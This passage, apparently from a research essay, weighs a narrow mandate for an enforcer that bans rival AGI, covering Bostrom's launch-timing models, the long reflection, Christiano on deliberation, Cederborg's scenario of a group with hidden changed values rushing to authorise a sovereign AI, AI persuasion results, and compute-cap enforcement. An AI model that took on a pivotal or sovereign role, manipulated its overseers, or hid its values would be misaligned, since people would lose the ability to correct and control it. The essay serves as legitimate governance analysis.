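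In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished two ways a state might be neutral between ideas of the good life. It is neutral in aim if nobody designs its institutions to favour one of them, and neutral in effect if its institutions don't influence which of them gain or lose followers. Rawls thought no constitution could be neutral in effect. For instance, a strict sect may lose its young people in a free society even though no law mentions it.

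A narrow mandate is neutral in aim if its founders forbid rival AGI because it might kill everybody, and not to help any religion, party or nation. A company that stops other people's AGI to protect its own profits is not neutral in aim, however few things it prohibits.

A narrow mandate can't be neutral in effect. Some movements will use permitted AI to win converts and others will refuse to, and by ignoring both, the enforcer will probably help the first group. But a broad mandate would have unequal effects too, so the critics need to say what is wrong with the particular effects of a narrow one.

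Rawls thought a state could offer no more than neutrality of aim, but his state also guarantees equal basic liberties and fair elections. A sect that loses its young people in such a state can still preach and vote. A narrow enforcer guarantees neither basic liberties nor fair elections. If a junta closes every newspaper, its opponents may lose followers because nobody is allowed to hear them. The enforcer can truthfully say that it never meant to help the junta. That answers the charge of taking sides, but it doesn't explain why the enforcer failed to help the junta's opponents. A supporter of the narrow mandate needs another defence for that.

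### Power without authority

One defence is that being able to do something doesn't give anyone the authority to do it. A powerful navy could police the streets of a weaker country, and the people living there would be right to object. The case for a narrow mandate already rests partly on legitimacy, because an emergency that justifies banning AGI doesn't justify deciding everything else.

This works well for elections, property laws and most coups, but badly for a plague that could kill everyone. If the founders were justified in banning AGI without the world's consent because everyone was about to die, the same reason would justify stopping such a plague. To defend not stopping it, they would have to show that the plague was less likely, less deadly or easier for someone else to stop than AGI was.

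Some kinds of help also require very little authority. Inspectors who find a weapons laboratory while looking for processors could telephone the country's health ministry, but a strictly narrow mandate would forbid even that. Bennett warned against confusing "I could have prevented it, but I did not" with having had nothing to do with a harm. The inspectors had no part in building the laboratory, but once they know about it, they can't say they had nothing to do with what happens next.

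A duty to warn would need limits. An enforcer that reported everything it saw to the local police would help a dictator find dissidents. Its founders could restrict the warnings to threats of mass death and choose who receives them. This limited duty would add a task to the enforcer's mandate without adding a prohibition.

### Others who could act

Another defence is that others can help too. Armies can stop a massacre and doctors can contain an outbreak, so a narrow mandate leaves these tasks to people with a better right to do them. This defence is convincing as long as those people can still act.

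An enforcer might have made other people unable to prevent a harm that it could prevent itself. To reach a secret AGI project, it might have to disable the army guarding the project, and that army might later have stopped an invasion. If the enforcer destroys processors, scientists may lose the computers they would have used to design a vaccine. It could also lead others to do less without taking anything from them. After an enforcer has stopped one plague, for example, governments might cut spending on public health because they believe it will stop the next one.

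Even if a country would have been safer had the enforcer never existed, that doesn't show that the enforcer did the harm rather than allowed it. Kagan gives the example of a king who refuses to feed his starving younger brother. If the king had never been born, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, but the king still lets him die rather than kills him.

Disarming someone is different from merely existing. Hosein imagines an attacker trying to break your legs with a baseball bat. You could parry the blows with a cricket bat, but somebody ties your hands. The attacker breaks your legs, but the person who tied your hands seems to be an accomplice. Fiona Woollard, who developed Foot's account, would count removing a barrier that belongs to the victim as doing harm. On Foot's account, removing a barrier only allows the harm. Woollard and Foot might therefore disagree about an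 enforcer that destroys a country's air defences and then ignores an air raid.

Hosein thinks that ordinary states don't wrong anyone when they forbid citizens to take the law into their own hands, because the restriction makes everybody safer and the state imposes it fairly. He adds that even an accomplice may not do just anything to put matters right. If you gave a villain the harpoon that sank the raft in the earlier example, you have a stronger duty to save the five swimmers, but you still may not drive over the injured man.

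An enforcer could also defend its restrictions as fair because everyone is safer without rival AGI, but a narrow enforcer protects people from only that danger, whereas a state usually offers police and courts in exchange for obedience. Most people think a state that imprisons someone must feed him and protect him from other prisoners. Similarly, an enforcer that disabled a country's army would owe that country some protection until the army recovered. To keep the mandate narrow, the founders would therefore have to choose methods that leave other people's defences in place.

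### A duty with no stopping point

Supporters of the narrow mandate can also ask where a duty to prevent harm would end. If the enforcer must stop massacres because it can, perhaps it must also stop every murder and every fatal road accident, and it would soon be running the world. *Killing in Good Conscience* similarly argues that Sunstein and Vermeule's logic would justify other injustices by the state as well as executions.

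Many philosophers who forbid killing allow exceptions when enough lives are at stake, though they are usually vague about how many. Sunstein and Vermeule suggest that most of them begin to waver at about 18 lives saved for each one taken. An enforcer with a vague threshold would be dangerous, because whoever decided that a case had passed the threshold could order it to do almost anything.

This is a good objection to a general duty to prevent harm, but the critics' argument doesn't require one. A lifeguard must rescue swimmers on her own beach without having to patrol every coast. Founders can consider how bad a harm is, whether anyone else can stop it, and how much freedom people would lose if the enforcer stopped it. A plague that could kill everyone might qualify on all three grounds, and a coup in a middling country on fewer. The founders can then add only the plague to the mandate.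 A supporter may predict that each addition will make the next one easier to demand. That could well be true, but it is a reason to distrust politicians, and the enforcer may still owe people protection from the plague.

A duty to protect people doesn't make it easier to justify hurting them. Hosein points out that a bodyguard fails her employer whether she lets someone punch him or punches him herself. A wider mandate would give the enforcer more reasons to help people without giving it permission to treat them more roughly.

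### When the ban takes away a cure

The enforcer contributes more directly to some deaths. AGI might cure diseases or prevent other disasters, and the ban would stop people who are trying to build it for that purpose.

Frances Kamm says that letting someone die can be more acceptable than killing him because he loses only life that he would have had with your help, and because requiring you to save him would interfere with you. Neither reason applies if the enforcer stops other people from developing a cure, since the patients lose help they would have received from somebody else, and the enforcer is the one interfering. The enforcer is then like a person who blocks an ambulance. Blocking an ambulance is right if it is carrying a bomb that is likely to go off, so the defence of the ban depends on how dangerous AGI is and how many people it might save.

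In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) compares these possibilities in a series of models. He considers only people who are already alive and leaves out stranger matters such as digital minds and aliens. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he likens launching superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it.

In his first model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it fails, everybody dies at once. With a probability of failure x, launching immediately increases life expectancy if

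(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 40, the threshold would be about 33 per cent.

The first model allows only an immediate launch or none. In the next one, safety research gradually reduces the risk, but people go on dying while they wait. The best delay is

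t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of an immediate launch and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is m₀, or 1/40, before a successful launch and m₁, or 1/1,400, after it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. For a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Fall in risk each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
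|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | none | 50 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 9.4 years | 19 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 3.9 years | 3 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 1.7 years | 1 per cent |

In the model, the optimal delay is longest when research progresses fairly slowly. If research achieves almost nothing, people die waiting for little benefit, and if it is very fast, they don't need to wait long. Never launching is optimal only if the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it.

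Under other assumptions, Bostrom finds that people who care less about the distant future should wait longer, unless they expect life after a launch to be much better than life now. People who are reluctant to gamble with the years they already have should also wait somewhat longer. The old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. In a more detailed version of the analysis, safety research is fastest just after AGI has become possible, when researchers can test the actual system, so the best plan is often to pause at that point for a few months or years. His overall advice is to reach that point quickly and then move slowly toward launch.

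A narrow enforcer could follow this advice if it permitted one careful project and let that project pause before a full launch. A ban with no end date could not, and on Bostrom's assumptions living people would usually lose far more years of life under it than they gained. He also describes how a ban could last too long by accident, just as a swimmer who dreads cold water may keep deciding to go in a minute later. Competition would normally stop people from postponing a launch forever, but a single dominant actor could keep postponing it, and an enforcer exists to remove competition.

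The models have serious limits. Nobody knows the risk of failure or how fast research will reduce it. In the models, every launch either kills everyone or gives people long, healthy lives, so they leave out a successful launch that makes somebody a dictator. They also give no weight to future generations. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could in theory be best if those generations count and the delay lowers existential risk. Supporters of the long reflection usually do count them, so they can reject the conclusion he draws from the models. But they would then be asking people who are now dying to accept the harm of delay for the sake of people who don't exist yet. Bostrom says his analysis does not imply any particular policy, and he warns that a badly run pause could encourage secret projects or create totalitarian controls.

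Founders who impose a ban can reduce the harm it causes. In Bostrom's example, people learn that medicine will cut deaths from ageing by 90 per cent within five years, even without AGI. Waiting 50 years for safer AGI could then do them less harm than waiting ten years would now. An enforcer that allowed medical AI and helped researchers use it safely would restore some of the benefits lost to the ban. It owes patients this more clearly than it owes anyone protection from a coup, because the ban is its own doing.

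### Severe suffering

A ban that delays a cure is at least meant to keep the patients alive. An enforcer that could stop torture but allows it so that people can keep deliberating is harder to defend.

This troubles even some people who want to keep the future open. The commenter quinn (not the philosopher Warren Quinn) strongly agrees with Soares's essay *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, but dreads being offered a button that would end suffering and also cause a lock-in. The commenter finds it very hard to weigh an open future, in which torture is still possible, against views that give priority to ending suffering.

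Torture is a difficult case for all the defences of a narrow mandate. The enforcer may lack authority over a prison camp, but the guards have no more right to torture prisoners than the enforcer has to stop them. Other people may be free to help, but they often can't reach the victims. The hope that people will judge better later doesn't help someone who is being tortured now.

An enforcer could do much less than quinn's button. It could forbid deliberate torture and leave people to decide whether grief, hard exercise or a painful religious rite belongs in a good life. That would be fighting a bad outcome rather than promoting a particular good one, which quinn's own rule seems to allow.

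Somebody would still have to decide what counts as torture, which animals and machines can feel it, and how far inspectors may go into prisons and homes to look for it. If they got this wrong, a strong enough enforcer might impose their mistake everywhere for a very long time. This risk is a good reason to begin with cases that almost nobody disputes, but a weaker reason to leave out torture altogether.

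The enforcer would be most clearly at fault if it had supplied the means of harm. Suppose it permits a company to run an AGI, and the company uses the AGI to create digital minds and torment them. The enforcer's founders would then be more like a government that arms a militia than a passer-by, especially if they knew what the company was likely to do. They could require every permit holder to promise not to torment digital minds. Checking that promise might need few new powers, because the enforcer would already have to inspect the company's computers for attempts to build an unauthorised AGI, but the inspectors would have to know how to recognise a mind in pain.

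## Would people use the time well?

Supporters of a narrow mandate tolerate some harm in the meantime because they expect later deliberation to be worth it. Soares is optimistic about this. But people might reason badly even with centuries to think, and rivalry might shape their conclusions more than argument does. Those who control the enforcer might also have reasons to cut the deliberation short.

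### The long reflection

In Ord's plan, the long reflection comes after humanity has made itself safe and before it sets out to achieve its potential. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the plan at length in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021) before attacking it. During the reflection, people would need to be fairly sure of their broad aims before taking any bold step that could lock in much of the future, such as redesigning human biology. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, named spreading to the stars as another such step. Its research agenda, reproduced in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), allows for tens of thousands of years of reflection, perhaps with improved cognitive abilities.

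Ord guessed that humanity could best reach safety with the bare minimum of binding international rules, just enough to stop actors in one or two countries from endangering everyone. He feared that a world run as one big country might become totalitarian or lock in bad values. His position resembles the case for a narrow mandate, except that his minimum would cover every existential risk.

He has since said more about how the reflection would work, in a discussion of Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026). It would have no formal structure. People would continue the messy process of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion that, in his view, has already brought dramatic moral improvement. Ideally the reflection would last thousands of years. He calculates that humanity could spend up to millions of years on it before losing an appreciable fraction of its future. He imagined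 it happening before superintelligence, with the help of narrower, safer tools such as theorem provers.

Ord is optimistic because ideas have improved over the last three thousand years, even though very few people were free to think about them. If humanity removes the traps and allows enough time, he expects it to succeed. The record is encouraging but hard to interpret. People judge past progress by present values, so a society whose values had decayed would probably also look back and see progress. Also, for most of that time the world had many separate societies, and none could stop all the others from trying something else.

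### Hanson's objection

Hanson thinks the plan requires far more control than its supporters admit. Within a few decades, many small choices in the same direction add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and he thinks it would deserve the name "world government".

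Hanson also doubts that the reflection would end. He expects people would get used to a static world of discussion and come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could veto it, and the regime might last forever. Hanson quotes Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), which asks why people who had managed 10,000 years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop. Stocker also doubts that anyone could solve moral philosophy in a vacuum. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the worry that restricting physical progress could weaken people's rationality and capacity for moral progress.

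Ord calls Hanson's target a straw man. He says that he and MacAskill want to delay radical steps, such as building superintelligence or scattering humanity across the galaxy, and that neither of them proposed banning every new technology until somebody proved it safe.

Hanson's critics offered other defences in an online discussion, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*. One argued that humans seem well adapted to a static society, because most of history was extremely static compared with the period since the Industrial Revolution. The critic agreed that an endless reflection was a real danger, but preferred it to extinction or to a world in which economic pressure had edited copied minds beyond recognition. Hanson would rather have an unconstrained economy of copied minds, described in his book *The Age of Em*, than an eternal reflection. No forecast could settle this disagreement, because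 the two sides want different things.

Another participant suggested that a reflection could permit many changes that are extremely hard to reverse, as long as it forbade those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. The reply was that, with unlimited effort and resources, perhaps nothing short of total extinction is irreversible, so such a rule would forbid almost nothing.

Much of Hanson's objection doesn't apply to a narrow enforcer, because it holds back only one technology, and he grants that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time might be possible. But his account of how societies change raises a different problem. If small choices add up within decades to changes that nobody can practically reverse, a society free to change everything except AGI will have remade itself several times before centuries of reflection are over. Nobody would have chosen the result, and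 the people who finally decided about AGI would have been shaped by it. His point about vetoes still applies, because people could get so used to the ban that a small group could keep it in place permanently.

The EA Forum's entry on the long reflection reports another objection, that safety and reflection can't be separate stages. Making the world safe may require the kind of momentous political decision that people were supposed to leave for the reflection. Setting up an enforcer is such a decision, even if its mandate is narrow. Ord accepts that putting safety before reflection is a simplification, but he still thinks it is roughly right because people should deal with current dangers first.

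### Rivalry while people think

In *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains how competition could spoil deliberation. He uses "deliberation" for learning about the world, working out what we want and resolving disagreements, and "competition" for making money, running campaigns and fighting wars. Deliberation lets people become who they want to be, while competition pushes them to become whoever can win and to adopt whichever ideology spreads best.

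Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could pause their competition until they have finished deliberating. Christiano thinks this would be difficult, because they would have to halt any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. He prefers what he calls decoupling, in which the competition continues but doesn't affect what Alice and Bob conclude. Each would have an aligned AI that competes for them by earning money, fighting if necessary and keeping its owner safe. Alice and Bob could then think in peace and tell their AIs afterwards what to do with the winnings.

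A ban on rival AGI does not pause competition, and it may also remove the means of separating deliberation from competition. An AI that could run Alice's businesses and defend her against Bob's AI would probably be an AGI. Without one, Alice and Bob have to compete themselves, and Christiano says years of this will inevitably make them different people. An enforcer could license such systems for everyone, but then it would have to decide how much help each person gets.

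Even good AI assistants wouldn't solve the problem of persuasion, and Christiano has no clean answer to it. Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other, but each can mislead the other or exploit the other's fears. Each also has a motive to become smarter faster so they can manipulate the other. They could separate and think alone for a long time, but one of them might come back hostile.

His hope for decoupling also assumes that people can compete hard without changing what they want. A patient party could copy whatever works for its rivals, gather resources that way, and spend them on its own values later. But when it hands power to successors, such as children, colonies, companies or AI systems, checking that they share its values takes time, so a party that cares less about this can expand faster. Several countries lost control of colonies that later became very influential, and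 today's most powerful societies are not the ones that police their members' opinions most strictly. If this pattern continues, values will keep shifting towards those that are easy to pass on. A ban on AGI would stop the fastest form of this shift, in which AI systems design their own successors, but not the slower forms.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom described where such selection might end. Humour, art and play may have survived partly because they advertised good qualities to mates and allies. In an economy of copied minds, they might become a waste of time, and minds that dropped them would multiply. Minds might hand over so many of their functions to standard software that nobody was conscious any more. Bostrom argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes what competition rewards. A narrow enforcer could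 not carry out such a policy, though it might not need to if its ban on AGI also kept people from copying minds.

Competition also has uses. Christiano is grateful that rivals will probably displace some dysfunctional communities, and he finds it a bit scary to imagine a world where everyone can only wait for such a community to come to its senses. In reply, the computer scientist Wei Dai suggested that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or raise living standards. Without that pressure, standards might drift as clothing fashions do, since people hold beliefs partly to signal who they are.

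Dai thought the future would easily lose more than half of its potential value to failures of deliberation. Christiano guessed it would lose about 10 per cent to failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent to harder ones. He thought competition might halve the first loss but would do little to reduce most of the second. He saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently, and Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of this, only examples of what he considered severe backsliding around him. Nobody has a way to check these guesses, but even Christiano, the more optimistic of the two, considered the problem about as important as AI alignment.

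Christiano thinks the avoidable loss would come mainly from people locking in a view too early, and less from ordinary bad reasoning, so he is most inclined to favour "paternalistic" restrictions on some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible. These restrictions would go beyond a ban on rival AGI, although their purpose is to protect deliberation.

### Judgement in unfamiliar conditions

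In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai argues that more time to think will not be enough. He considers humans bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and bad at noticing this. Flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophical arguments easily mislead them. Competition for status drives much of their behavior, but they rarely mention it when they discuss how to improve the world. He therefore wants humans to spend a long time correcting these flaws before anyone builds extremely powerful AI, and warns that they may fail.

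One reader compared moral judgement about unfamiliar situations to extending a trend line far beyond the data. A student may be sure she wants to be a doctor because her parents would be proud, then find in her first month of work that she hates it. She can change jobs, but a civilisation that had rebuilt the universe around a mistaken idea of happiness could not undo it. The same reader thought that people's conclusions may depend on the order in which they learn things, so people who reflect equally carefully could reach very different conclusions.

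If people judge best in conditions close to those they know, a ban on AGI helps by keeping the world familiar for longer. But weaker AI, new drugs and new media would keep changing the conditions in which people think. The reader suggested moving forward a little, seeing what happens and deliberating again, starting with changes that nearly everyone accepts, such as ending poverty. An enforcer that banned only AGI would permit this approach but could not make anyone follow it.

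Other readers thought Dai's list of flaws was partly mistaken. One argued that status-seeking may serve a purpose, because a culture that gave its highest honours to reflection might get little done. The same reader thought the real bottleneck was poor large-scale coordination and that this was a political problem. Ord agreed with Dai enough to regard the two proposals as parts of the same thing.

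Dai and Ord still disagree about whether security or correction comes first. Dai thinks humanity can secure itself only once the correction is largely complete, because until then people might go wrong or end the process early through overconfidence. Ord expects the traps to be slow enough for people to notice and avoid. Dai's hope depends on preserving the conditions for moral progress and giving no person or thing the power to derail it permanently. An enforcer strong enough to make a ban hold worldwide might have that power, so a narrow mandate would not remove his worry unless something also kept the enforcer within it.

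### Experiments on persuasion and deliberation

Part of this argument can be tested by experiment. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are a more demanding test of persuasion than asking people whether they have changed their minds.

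The systems in that study already exist, so a ban on future AGI would leave them in use. The result makes Christiano's worry about persuasion more pressing, because people could be deliberating among machines that argue better than any human. But a persuasive system can also be right, and a donation does not show that the donor was deceived. Making one donation is also a much smaller change than a shift in what somebody values for the next thirty years.

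Studies of organised deliberation are more encouraging. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), James Fishkin and colleagues described America in One Room, a national experiment in which more than 500 American registered voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. They read balanced briefing papers, talked in small groups with moderators and asked experts questions. A control group answered the same survey questions without taking part. Those who deliberated moved closer together across party lines on many policies and came to dislike the other party less.

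In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin and colleagues found that some effects lasted. About a year later, participants differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they actually voted. That is impressive for one weekend. However, the organisers had chosen the topics, balanced the briefing papers and kept the discussion civil. In a world with only a narrow enforcer, anyone with money or a persuasive AI could try to influence the discussion, and nobody would have to provide a moderator. People can also agree on a mistaken conclusion.

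Neither experiment comes close to testing reflection over decades. Such a test would have to cover people who grow up during the reflection, leaders who gain from prolonging or ending it, and slow changes in what everyone considers normal. The experiments make it plausible that q, the chance that reflection reveals the truth about a practice, depends a lot on how people organise their discussions, but they give no basis for estimating q.

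### Internal time pressure

Even people who reason well may decide to stop. Thomas Cederborg's *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (2024) describes how the end of outside competition could leave a motive to hurry among those in charge, which he calls internal time pressure. His main scenario is deliberately optimistic about everything else:

1. A group of people keep improving a method of enhancing their own intelligence. As a precaution against side effects, they try each new version on only a quarter of the group.
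2. They build a limited AI that copies them into software and permanently removes the threat from competing projects. It keeps them calm and sane, and guarantees that any AI they build next will pursue the goal they intend.
3. A majority vote can authorise a sovereign AI, the kind that acts on its own in the world. A majority can also take away the vote of members whose enhancement has gone wrong.
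4. A popular design for the sovereign already exists, and nobody has found a serious problem with it. The group plans to study it at length and to keep enhancing itself in the meantime.
5. The newest generation realises that the latest version of the method has changed its values. The others might discover this at any time and disenfranchise it.
6. If that happens, the newest generation loses its say in how the sovereign will interpret people's wishes, settle disagreements between them and respond to an off switch. So it has a reason to push for a launch before anyone notices.
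7. It persuades a majority, and the sovereign does exactly what the design requires, including whatever flaw nobody had found.

The newest generation can campaign on good arguments. It can say that the limited AI might be manipulating everyone, or that the next enhancement could produce a brilliant mind that hides alien values. The second danger is real, since the newest generation is itself hiding alien values. If it makes up a quarter of the voters, it needs the support of only a little over a third of the rest for a majority.

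Cederborg does not claim the launch is certain. The newest generation might confess and hope the others will treat its wishes kindly. The scenario also assumes that those whose values have changed notice the change before anyone else, care enough to gamble, and are persuasive. The last assumption is plausible, because a method that selects for people who can explain important new ideas will probably also select for persuasive people.

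The claim that most needs defending is that such clever people would overlook a serious flaw. Cederborg replies that building an AI to pursue a given goal takes a different skill from judging whether the goal is good, much as landing somebody on the Moon differs from predicting how the landing will affect society. He cites a version of coherent extrapolated volition in which delegates for different people's wishes negotiate in a kind of parliament. This version gives extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake, and the more harm they want, the more influence they get. The proposal was fairly prominent for years before anybody noticed this. He thinks a machine that carried it out faithfully would be much worse than extinction.

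In his second case, which requires no enhanced humans or secrets, a large population of ordinary people controls the limited AI. The AI will permit a sovereign only if two thirds of voters agree. One side has that majority today, but a minority with different values grows every year through ordinary politics. The larger side may launch its preferred AI while it still can. If, to use invented figures, its support is 70 per cent and falls by half a point a year, it will lose its two-thirds majority in about seven years, even if everybody had meant to reflect for longer.

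This case assumes that voters can foresee the trend, that few of them expect to change their minds, and that one vote is enough for a launch. Requiring a second vote twenty years later would weaken the motive, since a shrinking majority could expect to lose that vote. But the majority might abolish the rule while it still has the votes. This case is simpler than the first and, for any enforcer under political control, more realistic.

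A narrow mandate gives no protection in either case. The enforcer blocks only rival AGI, so it would not stop a sovereign AGI that its own voters had authorised. The ban also removes the outside threat, which leaves the group with permission to build AGI as the only one able to settle the future. A permanent ban without exceptions would prevent this, but it would also settle whether to build AGI, a question that people were supposed to keep open.

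Cederborg concedes that every added detail makes his story less likely. But he needs only one plausible route to disaster, because he is arguing against people who think the analysis of such goals can safely wait. His story shows that an enforcer might not give people much time, though not that this is the usual outcome. He wants the work on goals to begin now so that fewer flaws remain if somebody hurries.

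Readers also argued over whether Cederborg's limited AI performs a pivotal act. One objected that an AI that doesn't buy ample time can't perform one. Another cited Arbital's example of copying fifty researchers, which counts as a pivotal act because it greatly improves the odds of solving alignment, even though the researchers might still fail. Cederborg changed his essay's title anyway, because the original called the system a "pivotal act AI", which implied that launching it would be very good. Launching it would prove a disaster if the people it saved from rival AGI then built something worse than extinction. On Arbital's definition, then, nobody could be sure that the AI had performed a pivotal act until they saw what people did with the time.

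### Societies that would not use their options

Another objection to relying on later judgement comes from a debate about extinction. Some people argue that humanity should survive even if its future might be bad, because better-informed descendants could always choose extinction themselves. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* replies that the inhabitants of a terrible future are the least likely to make that choice, because if they could reflect carefully and act together, their future would probably not be so terrible.

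The essay collects several versions of this point. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that most of the expected harm in the future comes from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse choices than people do now. Lukas Gloor fears that things will accidentally pass a point of no return before compassionate people have any control. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that if people settle space before reflecting together, the distances could make coordinating afterwards much harder.

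The same reasoning applies to an enforcer, because a practice is often most harmful in the societies least able to recognise the harm. Suppose that half of all possible societies reflect well and have a 90 per cent chance of recognising a bad practice, while the other half reflect badly and have a 10 per cent chance. The average chance is 50 per cent. But suppose also that the practice is bad in a fifth of the societies that reflect well and in four fifths of those that reflect badly. A society where the practice is bad then has only a 26 per cent chance of recognising this, because most such societies reflect badly. Using the average would overestimate the value of being able to learn by nearly a factor of two.

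The figures are invented, but the pattern is likely for some practices, such as powerful propaganda, which does the most damage where people are already poor at checking what they hear. The pattern is less likely for others, such as a badly designed tax. That may cost a thoughtful society about as much as a careless one, and either society would notice the cost.

One reader thought the essay's title claimed too much, since its argument covers only preventing extinction and not other uses of option value. Gloor accepts that option value counts for something, because our descendants will know more and may find new considerations. Another reader warned that even after careful reflection, humans might choose dreadful things, such as harsh retribution or severe punishment of outsiders. Keeping humanity's options open doesn't necessarily keep one's own options open, so a person with unusual values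 may reasonably fear what the majority will decide.

This objection weakens the case for a narrow mandate but doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for a broad one. An enforcer's founders would be fallible too, and probably in a hurry, so their extra prohibitions could be as foolish as anything their descendants might choose. They have most reason to add rules that help people recognise and correct mistakes, such as a ban on irrevocable commitments or on jailing critics, and much less reason to trust themselves with rules about what a good life contains.

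## How far must a ban on rival AGI reach in practice?

An enforcer with only one prohibition could still be intrusive, because it has to make that prohibition hold everywhere. How much freedom people keep depends on what enforcement requires.

Destroying the hardware once would not be enough. Suppose a machine melted every graphics processor on Earth, as in Yudkowsky's example, and then switched itself off. Governments would treat its makers as enemies and rebuild the chip factories, and the race to AGI would start again, probably with more secrecy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world had given up both its AI chips and the industry that makes them. If people wanted longer than that to deliberate, the machine would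 have to destroy the hardware again, or someone would have to keep monitoring the factories.

A lasting enforcer must know where the world's AI chips are and what they are being used for. It must restrict research that would let people build AGI with few chips. It must also be able to inspect other countries and respond to anyone who breaks the ban. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, based partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

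Scher and his co-authors, who work on MIRI's technical governance team, have written a much longer draft. Its stated target is superintelligence, but it would in effect ban AGI too, because they want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. The enforcer would be a coalition of states led by the United States and China, with no AGI of its own.

### Chips and training

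The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. The authors would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Using more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as many for its V3 model, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025. To use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to submit its code and training data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller training runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

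Any set of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be in a declared facility under constant monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. That many chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Inspectors would use cameras and measure each facility's power consumption. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

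Monitoring like this has precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency watches over 700 nuclear facilities, using more than 1,400 cameras. But computing has many more civilian uses than enriched uranium, and the limits would depend on a project's size rather than its purpose. A company that wanted to train a large model to translate legal documents would need an exemption, even if it had no interest in AGI.

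A technical body under the two leading governments could grant exemptions for uses such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests. This would reduce the harm the ban does, but it would also let officials of a worldwide agency help decide which industries get better AI. Supporters of a narrow mandate want to leave competition between companies alone.

### Research and researchers

AI also improves through better methods, so limiting computation alone would not stop progress. Under the draft, states would restrict research on training general-purpose AI more efficiently, on training it across scattered computers, and on designing or manufacturing better AI chips. They would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching any of this research that the technical body prohibited. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

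How intrusive a ban became would depend on how many people could contribute to AGI. Scher and colleagues think that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced AI. They estimate that top companies employ about 5,000 researchers, the main conferences draw about 70,000 people, and the relevant hardware companies employ around a million. An enforcer could watch a few thousand researchers without most people noticing. It would have to monitor much more widely if a handful of unknown people with ordinary computers could make progress toward AGI.

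States have restricted science before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech.

A research ban could also interfere with the deliberation it was meant to protect. The authors want to be able to extend the ban to other possible routes to superintelligence, such as connectomics, the mapping of connections between nerve cells. But Bensinger expects people to spend part of the stable period learning how the human brain encodes morality. If that work requires detailed maps or simulations of the brain, the enforcer might prohibit some of the research that was supposed to make people wiser. It could grant an exemption if inspectors could tell a study of moral thinking from an attempt to build a mind.

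### Why the burden grows

On past trends, the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To remain equally sure that nobody was building AGI, the enforcer would have to reduce the largest set of chips it leaves unmonitored at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three.

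Small sets of chips are also the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. So the limit would be hard to enforce from the first day, and eventually inspectors would have to watch home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

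They propose the research ban to prevent this, so the enforcer would restrict more science now to avoid watching more homes later. If the research ban worked perfectly, the chip limit could stay at 16 indefinitely. If it only slowed progress, so that the computation needed for AGI fell by a factor of 1.1 each year instead of three, the limit would still fall below one chip after about 30 years. A ban on rival AGI might therefore leave ordinary people alone for a few decades, then require surveillance of their homes long before a centuries-long reflection ended.

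Progress can also come suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. In such cases, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits at once, but keeping them tighter for more than 30 days would require the approval of the two leading governments.

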